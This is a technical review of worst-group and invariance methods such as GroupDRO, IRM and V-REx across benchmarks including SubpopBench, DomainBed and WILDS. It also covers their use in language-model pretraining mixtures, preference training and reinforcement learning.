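Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench to test 20 methods on subpopulation shift. The methods include ERM, GroupDRO and IRM, but not V-REx. The 12 datasets consist of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best on validation data and repeated the training with three random seeds.

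They also measured how strongly each dataset exhibits each type of shift. For spurious correlations they use

2I(A; Y) / (H(A) + H(Y)),

where I(A; Y) is the information that the attribute gives about the label and H is entropy. The value is 0 if attribute and label are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It is 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA and 0.04 for MultiNLI. The low value for MultiNLI supports Idrissi and colleagues' conjecture that its spurious correlation is mild. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the value is close to zero, but one class is much rarer than the other.

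The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on six of the datasets, for methods that may use group labels. Jeong, Kahng and Kim reprint the SubpopBench scores in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, beside those of their own 2025 method, which is in the last row. The SubpopBench models in this comparison were chosen for the best worst-group accuracy on the test set, so their scores are somewhat too high.

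| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | MetaShift | CheXpert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 82.6 | 50.2 | 65.8 |
| IRM | 74.5 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 83.0 | 34.4 | 63.6 |
| GroupDRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 70.6 | 76.0 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Reweighting | 86.9 | 89.7 | 72.5 | 68.8 | 85.6 | 75.7 | 79.9 |
| Multi-Expert DRO | 83.8 | 90.4 | 73.4 | 75.7 | 85.9 | 75.0 | 80.7 |

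GroupDRO beats ERM on all six datasets, by 3 to 26 points. IRM does slightly worse than ERM on average and much worse on CheXpert, where the main difficulty is a rare class rather than a misleading feature. Simple reweighting matches GroupDRO except on MultiNLI, as it did for Idrissi and colleagues.

The scores also vary a lot between studies. GroupDRO reaches 78.6% on Waterbirds here, 87.1% in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, and 91.4% in those of Sagawa and colleagues. This 13-point range for the same method on the same data is larger than most of the differences between methods.

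Yang and colleagues find that existing methods help with spurious correlations and rare classes, but help little when one attribute is rarer than another and not at all when an attribute never occurs in training. To find out why, they balanced the data separately for the last layer and for the rest of the network. Balancing for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and by 11.9 on those with rare classes, while balancing for the rest of the network made almost no difference. With rare attributes, only balancing for the rest of the network helped, and only by 1.1 points. Neither helped with attributes missing from training. ERM therefore learns features that are good enough for some shifts but not for all.

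### Multi-Expert DRO

Jeong and colleagues' method gives each group its own last layer, called a head, on top of a shared network. Let R_ij be the risk of head i on group j. The objective is

min over θ of [ R₁₁ + R₂₂ + … + R_mm + γ × (largest R_ij) ].

The first terms lower each head's risk on its own group, and the last term lowers the highest risk of any head on any group. If head 1 has risks of 0.1 and 0.6 on groups 1 and 2, head 2 has risks of 0.5 and 0.2, and γ = 0.5, the objective is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

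The last term matters because a test example's group is unknown. In Waterbirds every group has a single label, so a head trained only on its own group could always output that label. At test time, the method averages the heads' outputs or uses a small additional network to weight them for each input. Cross-entropy is convex in the outputs, so the loss of the averaged output is at most the average of the heads' losses. The averaged model's risk on any group therefore cannot exceed the largest R_ij.

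Jeong and colleagues describe this as a larger uncertainty set because it covers m² head-group pairs instead of m groups. But only the heads are new, and the test distributions are still mixtures of the same m groups, so the objective adds no guarantee for environments outside those mixtures.

Multi-Expert DRO averaged 69.5% over eight SubpopBench datasets, and GroupDRO averaged 67.4%. GroupDRO with several heads scored 67.8%, so most of the gain comes from the new objective rather than the extra heads. Other older methods came closer to Multi-Expert DRO. Reweighting scored 68.7%, and LISA, which trains on blends of different examples, scored 69.3%.

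In a separate test with five runs per method, Multi-Expert DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than GroupDRO on both CelebA (89.4% compared with 85.7%) and Waterbirds (86.3% compared with 84.1%). Its average accuracy was lower by 1.5 points on CelebA and 1.9 points on Waterbirds. Only the CelebA gain in worst-group accuracy is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

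A model can improve its worst-group accuracy and become less useful in other ways. Across the models Yang and colleagues trained, accuracy on a group-balanced test set rose with worst-group accuracy, but the lowest precision of any class fell. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, also got worse.

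The clinical notes show how large the effect can be. The task is to predict whether a hospital patient will die.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Lowest class precision | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.1% | 18.7% | 63.1% | 2.1% |
| GroupDRO | 76.1% | 72.6% | 25.7% | 22.2% |

The class with the lowest precision is almost certainly the patients who die, because they are rare. About 63% of the patients the ERM model predicts will die do die, but it misses most of the deaths in its worst group. GroupDRO detects far more of those deaths, but only about 26% of the patients it flags die.

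Giving the two classes equal total weight would have a similar effect. Suppose 10% of patients die, but training gives deaths and survivals equal total weight. The odds of death in the weighted data are then nine times the true odds, and a patient whose real risk is 10% gets a prediction of 50%. Rescaling the probabilities afterward can correct the calibration. The lower precision is harder to avoid, because a model that flags more patients usually flags more who survive. Which model is better depends on how harmful missed deaths and false alarms are.

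### Training without group labels

Most datasets have no labels for the attribute that misleads the model. Yang and colleagues also ran their benchmark without group labels in either the training or the validation data. GroupDRO then treats each class as a group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | MetaShift | CheXpert | Average |
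|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 66.4 | 82.1 | 41.7 | 63.4 |
| GroupDRO over classes | 73.1 | 68.3 | 61.5 | 64.1 | 83.1 | 74.7 | 70.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2 | 48.3 | 51.0 | 65.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 | 63.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.0 | 73.7 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 81.4 | 75.8 | 74.7 |

Without group labels, GroupDRO loses 21 points on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI, but none on CheXpert, where the classes are the groups that matter. Last-layer retraining has the best average, but its 89.0% on Waterbirds is probably due largely to the validation data it retrains on, in which the backgrounds are already balanced within each class.

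Other methods, such as Just Train Twice (JTT), try to infer the groups. JTT trains an ordinary model for a short time, then trains a second model with more weight on the training examples that the first one got wrong. If the first model learns only the background in Waterbirds, it misclassifies exactly the 240 training images with a misleading background. Counting each of these 19 times gives 3,498 landbirds on land and 3,496 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 1,064 on land, so the background carries almost no information about the label.

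JTT depends on the first model making its mistakes on the small groups. If the first model trains for too long, it makes no mistakes on the training data. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the first model misclassifies about as many mislabeled images as minority ones, and the second model gives both extra weight.

JTT also depends on group labels to choose its settings. On CelebA, it scored 70.0% when the model was chosen by worst-group test accuracy, but only 48.3%, below ERM, when the model was chosen without group labels.

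In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) also start from an ordinary model, but then divide the training examples into two environments so that IRM's penalty for this model is as large as possible. Colored MNIST shows why this can work. A model that relies on color has a penalty of about 0.015 in the two original training environments, but about 2.24 if one environment contains all the images where color matches the label and the other contains the rest.

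The new environments suit both families of methods. The color rule fails completely on one part of the data, as it does when the images are sorted by color and label, so GroupDRO should choose shape. Each environment also contains both labels, so IRM and V-REx can use the environments and should choose shape too.

But if the first model relies on shape, the division separates images by whether their shape matches the label, and the second stage learns to avoid shape. Both methods therefore assume that ordinary training picks up the spurious feature first.

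Group labels matter less for choosing between trained models. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for deciding when to stop training, using validation data without group labels. When they stopped at the highest accuracy on the worst class, worst-group accuracy was an average of 1.8 points lower across six datasets than with the best possible choice. When they stopped at the highest overall accuracy, it was 15.0 points lower on average and 30.9 points lower on CheXpert.

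The rule works if the worst group belongs to a class on which the model is less accurate, as with blond men in CelebA. It would fail on Colored MNIST, where a model that relies on color is equally accurate on both classes.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compares how 14 methods perform on domains never seen in training, using seven image datasets and the paper's own software, DomainBed. One of the datasets, PACS, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object.

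The researchers held out each domain in turn for testing and trained on the rest, using the training domains as the groups for GroupDRO. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 models in total.

No method improved on ERM's average accuracy by more than one point, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. With validation data from the training domains, ERM averaged 66.6%, V-REx 65.6%, IRM 65.4% and GroupDRO 64.8%. CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, scored highest at 67.5%.

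Much of the deficit comes from DomainNet, where ERM scored 40.9% while GroupDRO, IRM and V-REx all scored between 33% and 34%. Over the other six datasets, ERM averaged 70.9% and V-REx 71.0%. DomainNet includes both photographs and quick doodles, so its domains may differ too much in difficulty for objectives that compare or prioritize risks. That would resemble the problem of a noisy worst group, but the scores alone cannot confirm this explanation.

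The results for V-REx show that a small lead on one dataset means little. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tested V-REx on four of the datasets and took the other methods' scores from the 2020 version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study. On PACS, ERM scored 85.7%, IRM 84.4% and V-REx 85.8%. When the 2021 version of the study tested all three together, ERM scored 85.5%, IRM 83.5% and V-REx 84.9%. V-REx went from 0.1 points ahead of ERM to 0.6 points behind, and both differences are within the margin of error.

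Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that most methods can match ERM because some of their settings turn them into ERM. A penalty strength near zero does this for V-REx. The network mattered more than the objective. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) improved the ERM baseline further with several changes to training, some of which added more than two points.

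The choice of datasets also favors ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes how the images look but probably not which label is correct. For example, the correct label for a drawing of a dog is still "dog". This is close to pure covariate shift, where IRM has no features to remove. GroupDRO's guarantee does not apply either, because no mixture of photographs and cartoons looks like a set of sketches. The result is therefore weak evidence about cases where a correlation changes.

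### How model selection changes the ranking

Researchers who tune a method for an unseen domain have to decide which data to tune it on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. It assumes that the test domain is similar to them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains with each training domain left out in turn and picks the settings that do best on the missing domains. It assumes that the test domain is another draw from the same population of domains.
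- **Test-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the test domain. It shows what a method could achieve, but isn't a fair test of generalization to unknown domains.

The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and rule | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, training domains | 85.5 | 83.5 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| PACS, leave one out | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 81.3 |
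| PACS, test domain | 86.7 | 84.5 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| Colored MNIST, training domains | 51.5 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 51.8 |
| Colored MNIST, leave one out | 36.7 | 40.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 |
| Colored MNIST, test domain | 57.8 | 67.7 | 61.1 | 67.0 |
| All seven, training domains | 66.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 65.6 |
| All seven, leave one out | 63.2 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 60.6 |
| All seven, test domain | 68.7 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.2 |

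On PACS, a different method scores highest under each model-selection rule, although the differences are small. On Colored MNIST, the invariance penalties work only under some of the rules.

The Colored MNIST scores are averages over three test environments, in which color matches the label 80%, 90% and 10% of the time. When the 10% environment is in the training data, the opposing correlations roughly cancel, so even ERM should rely on shape. A model that used shape in those two cases, and color when tested on the 10% environment, would average (75 + 75 + 10)/3, or about 53%. With training-domain validation, all four methods score close to that.

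IRM and V-REx reach about 67% with test-domain validation. The random search therefore found models that rely less on color, but training-domain validation did not select them. Color has the same correlation with the label in the training-domain validation images as in the training images, so a color-based model scores higher on them.

Leave-one-domain-out validation cannot solve this problem with only three environments. Holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves one for training. The variance of a single risk is zero, so V-REx trains exactly like ERM during validation, whatever its penalty strength.

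Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. This applies most to the invariance penalties, because they are designed to give up accuracy on the training domains. Settings are easier to choose for GroupDRO with known groups, since a validation set with a few examples from each group measures the worst-group performance it is designed to improve.

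### WILDS and other benchmarks

Koh and colleagues' benchmark, WILDS, instead supplies a validation set for model selection from domains in neither the training set nor the test set. Jeong and colleagues tested Multi-Expert DRO on three of its datasets and took the other methods' scores from earlier work. In iWildCam the task is to identify animals in camera-trap photographs, and in PovertyMap it is to estimate poverty from satellite images.

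| Method | Camelyon17, accuracy | iWildCam, F1 | PovertyMap, worst-group correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | | 0.45 |
| ERM, pretrained on ImageNet | 84.2% | 31.0% | |
| IRM | 64.2% | 15.1% | 0.43 |
| GroupDRO | 68.4% | 23.9% | 0.39 |
| V-REx | 71.5% | | |
| Multi-Expert DRO | 87.8% | 31.5% | 0.49 |

On Camelyon17, the scores of ERM without pretraining, IRM, GroupDRO and V-REx vary by seven or eight points between runs, so their ranking is unreliable. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, raises ERM's score by 13 points, a far larger gain than V-REx or GroupDRO gives. Multi-Expert DRO beats pretrained ERM by 3.6 points on Camelyon17 and by half a point on iWildCam.

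Guo and Yang also used Camelyon17 in their federated experiments, where a method that minimized the average loss performed best. They tested worst-client training but not IRM or V-REx, so their results don't show which family works better for federated learning.

OoD-Bench (Ye and colleagues, 2022) is one of two other benchmarks that separate new kinds of input from changed correlations, which DomainBed mixes together. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) cites OoD-Bench as further evidence that no method clearly outperforms ERM.

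The other is GOOD, a benchmark for graph data, such as molecules. GOOD's *Leaderboard* reports average scores over ten runs, separately for covariate shift and concept shift. One task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV, using test molecules whose core structures differ from those in training. Under covariate shift, IRM scored 70.2, ERM 69.6, V-REx 69.3 and GroupDRO 68.2. Under concept shift, ERM scored 72.5, V-REx 72.2, IRM 71.8 and GroupDRO 71.5. Scores vary by one to four points from run to run, so no method is clearly best on this task under either shift.

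### Label noise

If the penalties work on Colored MNIST but rarely elsewhere, Colored MNIST must have some property that other datasets lack. Qiao and Low propose label noise as one such property. A quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST are wrong, and a network large enough to memorize them learns differently from one trained on clean labels.

Their argument extends Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues' account of memorization. Suppose a spurious feature matches the true label for a share s of n training examples, and a share ρ of the labels are then flipped at random. A model that relies on the invariant features has to memorize the ρn flipped examples. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize every example where that feature disagrees with the given label, which is (1 − s)(1 − ρ)n + sρn. The difference is

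(1 − s)(1 − 2ρ)n.

With 1,000 examples, s = 0.95 and no noise, the invariant model memorizes nothing and the spurious model memorizes 50 examples. With 25% noise, the invariant model memorizes 250 and the spurious model 275, so the invariant model's advantage falls from 50 examples to 25. Qiao and Low prove that, for linear classifiers, the spurious solution has smaller parameters when the spurious feature is simple enough to outweigh this advantage. Training favors small parameters, so noise makes ERM more likely to rely on the spurious feature.

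IRM and V-REx make memorization harder. Qiao and Low calculate how the IRMv1 penalty changes the gradient for one example. With a penalty strength of 100, the gradient reverses once the model gives the example's label a probability slightly above 50%, and stays reversed until about 78%. The model has to cross this range to memorize the example. The calculation simplifies IRMv1, which squares the average derivative over a whole environment, not the derivative for each example.

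GroupDRO does not prevent memorization, since memorizing every label minimizes both its objective and ERM's. It only slows memorization by concentrating on the worst group first.

Experiments on Colored MNIST are consistent with this account. With almost no label noise, ERM did about as well as the other methods. As the noise increased, IRM and V-REx performed best, with GroupDRO slightly behind. Qiao and Low then trained for four times as long with 25% noise. ERM and GroupDRO memorized the wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx with strong penalties mostly did not.

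They also tested two natural-image datasets, dividing each into two environments, one with twice as many minority examples as the other. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first with the original labels and then with 10% of the training labels changed.

| Method | Waterbirds, original / noisy | CelebA, original / noisy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 / 64.6 | 71.7 / 65.4 |
| GroupDRO | 82.6 / 65.6 | 71.9 / 61.7 |
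| IRM | 78.5 / 63.3 | 75.4 / 62.4 |
| V-REx | 78.3 / 66.6 | 73.9 / 69.9 |

Noise lowers every method's score. V-REx scores highest on both noisy datasets, but it beats ERM by only 2.0 and 4.5 points, and IRM scores below ERM on both. When Qiao and Low instead used the four groups as environments, V-REx fell slightly behind ERM on both noisy datasets. On four DomainBed datasets with noisy labels, IRM and V-REx rarely matched ERM.

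Qiao and Low offer several explanations. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, which leaves less time to memorize noise. The spurious feature may not be easier to learn than the real one. For example, gender may be harder to recognize in a photograph than hair color. The environments may also be too similar. In their version of Waterbirds, the background matches the bird about 97% of the time in one environment and 93% in the other, while the two training environments of Colored MNIST differ by ten points.

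Resistance to noise is thus most likely to help when many labels are wrong, the spurious feature is simple and strong, and a large network trains from scratch for a long time. Qiao and Low found no clear evidence of a benefit on real data.

### The effect of pretraining

Since pretraining reduces memorization and adds so much accuracy on Camelyon17, it may matter more than the choice of objective. Yang and colleagues tested this by varying the pretraining data. With ERM training on Waterbirds, a vision transformer had a worst-group accuracy of 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million labeled images, 69.9% after 14 million, and 82.7% after 3.6 billion photographs from Instagram. The gain of more than 30 points is over three times GroupDRO's lead over ERM on the same dataset.

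However, more data does not always help. A transformer of the same size trained on 400 million captioned images reached only 40.4%. The problem also persists in newer models. In 2026, Roder and Schweighofer measured a 16-point gap for Qwen3-VL.

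## Worst-group training of language models

Most of the language experiments described so far trained classifiers, with groups defined partly by the label. A model that writes text has no such labels, so its groups must be defined in other ways. In pretraining, a group is usually a source of text, such as Wikipedia or GitHub. In preference training, where people choose between pairs of answers, it is a population of raters. In reinforcement learning, it can be a type of problem or a level of difficulty, and in federated fine-tuning, it is a client.

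### DoReMi

Developers who pretrain a language model have to decide how much text to take from each source. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use GroupDRO to choose this mixture in three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with GroupDRO over the sources. Record the source weights at every step and average them.
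3. Set the proxy aside and train a large model in the ordinary way on text sampled with the average weights.

The second step minimizes the largest excess loss,

min over θ of max over α of Σ_i α_i [ L_i(θ) − L_i(reference) ],

where L_i is the loss per token on source i and α_i is its weight. The reference model's loss stands in for the lowest achievable risk in the excess-risk objective, so unpredictable sources don't take all the weight.

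Xie and colleagues tested the method on the Pile, which in its full form has 22 sources. The two small models had 280 million parameters each and together needed 8% as much computation as the large one, which had 8 billion. The large model's average accuracy on five language tasks was 6.5 points higher than that of a model trained on the Pile's default mixture, and it reached that model's final accuracy after 75,000 of 200,000 training steps. Log-perplexity fell on all 22 sources, and on the worst of them it fell from 1.71 to 1.46.

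The new mixture looks odd for a worst-group method because it raises general web text from 11% of the data to 61% and cuts PubMed Central's biomedical papers from 11% to 0.5%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples to learn very predictable text and gains little from more examples of very unpredictable text, so adding text between these extremes can improve performance on every domain.

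On a second dataset with eight sources, they ran the method again, using the first round's weights to train a new reference model. The resulting mixture did about as well as one that other researchers had tuned on the evaluation tasks.

These results are weak evidence on whether GroupDRO itself trains better language models. A proxy with 1 billion parameters had a higher loss on all 22 sources than an ordinary model of the same size. But an ordinary model trained on the mixture defined by that proxy's source weights still beat one trained on the default mixture on 19 sources. The larger proxy put most of the extra weight on a different collection of web pages. Since quite different mixtures beat the default, the default was probably easy to beat.

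### Replications and rival methods

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared DoReMi with the simplest alternative, equal shares of every source. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of sources. The table gives perplexity averaged over the sources; lower is better.

| Sources | Equal shares | DoReMi |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, Stack Exchange | 16.5 | 16.2 |
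| GitHub, C4 web text | 36.0 | 41.3 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | 47.2 | 47.0 |
| Scientific papers, books, Stack Exchange | 35.1 | 34.7 |
| Common Crawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | 48.5 |
| All seven sources | 26.4 | 27.1 |

DoReMi needs two extra training runs, yet its three wins over equal shares are small and two of its three losses are large. According to Chen and colleagues' analysis, its update raises a source's weight based only on that source's excess loss, so it ignores how much training on one source helps with another. Their method estimates these effects during training and beat equal shares in all six cases, by 0.27 points on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DoReMi, which aims to improve the worst source rather than the average.

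*DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on the same seven kinds of source, with a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy. With 6 billion tokens of text, DoReMi lowered overall log-perplexity from 4.22 to 4.13, compared with the sources' natural proportions, and lowered it on books, the hardest source, from 4.78 to 4.66. But log-perplexity rose on three small sources, and on GitHub it went from 2.64 to 3.42. With 30 billion tokens, every source except Common Crawl improved, though the overall gain was only 0.02. Accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, rose by about half a point in both cases, but all the models scored about 26% or less and guessing gives 25%, so the rise is almost no evidence of greater ability.

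A rival method, *RegMix* (2024), trains 512 tiny models on random mixtures, fits a regression that predicts loss from the mixture, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. In its experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, average accuracy over the 14 tasks reported was 45.1% for the Pile's default mixture, 46.8% for DoReMi's and 47.3% for RegMix's. The comparison may put DoReMi at a disadvantage, because it used DoReMi's published weights rescaled to the 17 sources that were still available. Training on general web text alone also scored 46.8%, so much of DoReMi's benefit on such tasks may come from using more web text.

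Papers on other methods report similar gains over DoReMi. *DoGE* (2023) beat DoReMi on five of seven sources and produced weights that depended less on the size of the proxy model. *RegMix-D* (2026), which changes the mixture during training, outperformed both DoReMi and RegMix with a 1-billion-parameter model. A mixture chosen with a small model may be wrong for a large one. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), the best share of knowledge-rich text grew with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code shrank.

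None of these comparisons repeats the original 8-billion-parameter experiment. They do make it doubtful that DoReMi reliably beats simpler ways of choosing a mixture.

The groups in GroupDRO can also be the tasks a model is meant for, instead of the sources it learns from. *GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) keeps one set of weights for tasks and another for sources. A task gains weight when its loss falls by a smaller percentage than other tasks' losses, and a source gains weight when its text helps the tasks that currently have the most weight. If one task's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.9 and another's from 2.0 to 1.9, the first has improved by 2.5% and the second by 5%, so the first gains weight. Measuring relative improvement removes the need for a reference model. But a task that has reached its lowest achievable loss also stops improving, so it could gain weight with no benefit.

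Fan and colleagues report better results than several other mixing methods on six reasoning benchmarks, with models of 125 million and 0.7 billion parameters.

### Preference training with several populations

After pretraining, developers often train a model on people's choices between two answers. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does this without a separate reward model. For each pair, let h be how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus how much it has raised that of the rejected one. The DPO loss is −log σ(βh), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant.

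Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply GroupDRO to this loss:

min over models of max over groups g of [ average of −log σ(βh) on group g ].

The method's abbreviation, GRPO, more often stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement-learning method in which a "group" is a set of answers the model gives to one question. That method is not designed to protect the worst-off group of people.

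When groups of raters prefer incompatible answers, the worst group's loss can't be reduced very far. Suppose 90% of raters always prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 10% always prefer B. Ordinary DPO gives the majority a loss of 0.11 and the minority a loss of 2.30. Worst-group training gives both a loss of log 2, or 0.69. This is the loss at h = 0, where the model's preference between A and B is the same as before training.

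Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by adding the group to the prompt. The model can then prefer A for one group and B for the other, as long as someone tells it which group a user belongs to.

They tested the method on Gemma-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, using survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred answer was the country's most popular one, and the rejected answer was chosen at random from the other options. Over five runs, the worst-performing country had a lower loss and higher accuracy than with the ordinary version of the training. Both versions used a squared loss in place of DPO's.

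The method gave most of the extra weight to groups 2 and 5. If the groups follow the order the paper lists the countries in, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data of the five countries, so weighting each country by the inverse of its amount of data would have lowered Japan's weight. The untuned model already did worse on these two groups, so the difficulty did not come from a shortage of preference data. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little when groups are equally large and equally difficult.

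Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict people's choices, then trains the language model to earn a high reward. A single reward model fits the average of everyone's preferences. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove what they call an impossibility result. The resulting language model serves a group less well than it could, and the shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the raters shrinks.

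Their objective keeps one reward function r_u for each group u:

max over models of [ min over u of (average reward r_u) − β × (KL divergence from the original model) ].

The algorithm works without group labels. It assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits the reward models, and repeats both steps. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time on the reward of the group that is currently worst off.

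The objective still produces a single model for everyone, so it cannot remove a real conflict between groups. It also has to compare rewards between groups, but people's choices reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to every reward in one group would not change how well the rewards explain its choices, but it could change which group counts as worst off. The comparison therefore depends on how the designer sets the zero point for each group.

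In a first experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min version produced short, positive ones. Because a review can be both positive and short, the experiment does not test the harder case in which the groups' preferences conflict.

A second experiment used the language model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When one group had ten times as many raters as the other, a single reward model correctly predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42.0% of the minority's. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging for each group, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. Each cell gives the percentages for groups A and B. When the groups have unequal numbers of raters, B is the minority.

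| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Max-min training raises the minority's figure by 10 to 15 points over the ten-to-one model without lowering the majority's. With only 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, but the results are consistent across the three datasets. Both groups can gain because the comparison is with the original model, not with the best model for each group. Max-min training's lead over the model trained on equal groups is much smaller, so balancing the data may provide much of the benefit, as with image classifiers.

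### Reinforcement learning on problems of different difficulty

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds GroupDRO to Group Relative Policy Optimization. The base method samples several answers to a question and scores each one by subtracting the mean reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, it scores about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, and training makes the right answer more likely. If all four are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

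Their groups are levels of difficulty, which the algorithm updates during training. It tracks how often at least one of eight answers to a problem is correct and sorts the problems into bins by that rate. One version uses GroupDRO's exponential rule to give more weight to bins with a high average loss. Another keeps the weights equal but samples more answers for some bins and fewer for others, while keeping the average at four answers per problem.

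They trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

| Parameters | Base method | More weight on some bins | More answers for some bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains of five to seven points are in average score, measured at each run's best checkpoint. The only worst-group result comes from a small study on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 37.7% with a simpler form of GroupDRO and to 39.6% with the paper's version.

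It is unclear whether the method favors the hardest problems. Late in training, most of the weight was on bins 6 to 8, which the paper defines as problems the model solves in 60% to 90% of recent checks. However, one caption describes the lowest bin as the solved one, which suggests the opposite order. The weights follow the reinforcement-learning loss, which need not be highest where the model fails most often. That may be an advantage, since the model would learn nothing from problems it never solves, however much weight they had.

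### Federated fine-tuning

Recent studies that fine-tune language models across clients more often measure the worst client's performance than train to improve it. In *When More Parameters Hurt* (2026), clients with very different data fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, by training a few added parameters. Average accuracy passed 75% by the fifth round, when the worst client was still at 2%. The worst client's accuracy then swung between 15% and 32% until training ended at round 50.

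*Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) studies how the choice of pretrained model affects the worst client. Using a model pretrained on similar text had a positive effect on all three datasets under ordinary federated averaging (0.05 to 0.21), but a negative effect under Ditto, which trains a personal model for each client (−0.20 to −0.52). How clients combine their training can therefore matter more than which model they start from.

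Neither result comes from a test of worst-client weights. The closest evidence still comes from language models trained from scratch, such as those in Google's keyboard experiment and the 2019 experiment with film dialogue and written text. It is not yet known whether such weights would help a large pretrained model.

### Invariance penalties

Researchers have also tried invariance methods on language models, but there is less evidence for them than for GroupDRO. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) adapts IRM by treating the model's main body as the representation and the final layers that predict words as the classifiers.

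The more recent *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) considers safety training in two contexts, one with reliable feedback and one where the feedback may be noisy. A V-REx penalty can make the model worse in the reliable context, as it can on easy environments, and this is the only context whose feedback developers can trust. The paper proposes treating the reliable context's risk as a constant when computing the penalty's gradient, so that the penalty can only pull the noisy context's risk toward the reliable one's.

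No one appears to have pretrained a language model with an invariance penalty at the scale of DoReMi's 8-billion-parameter run, or to have directly compared such penalties with worst-group training on large language models.
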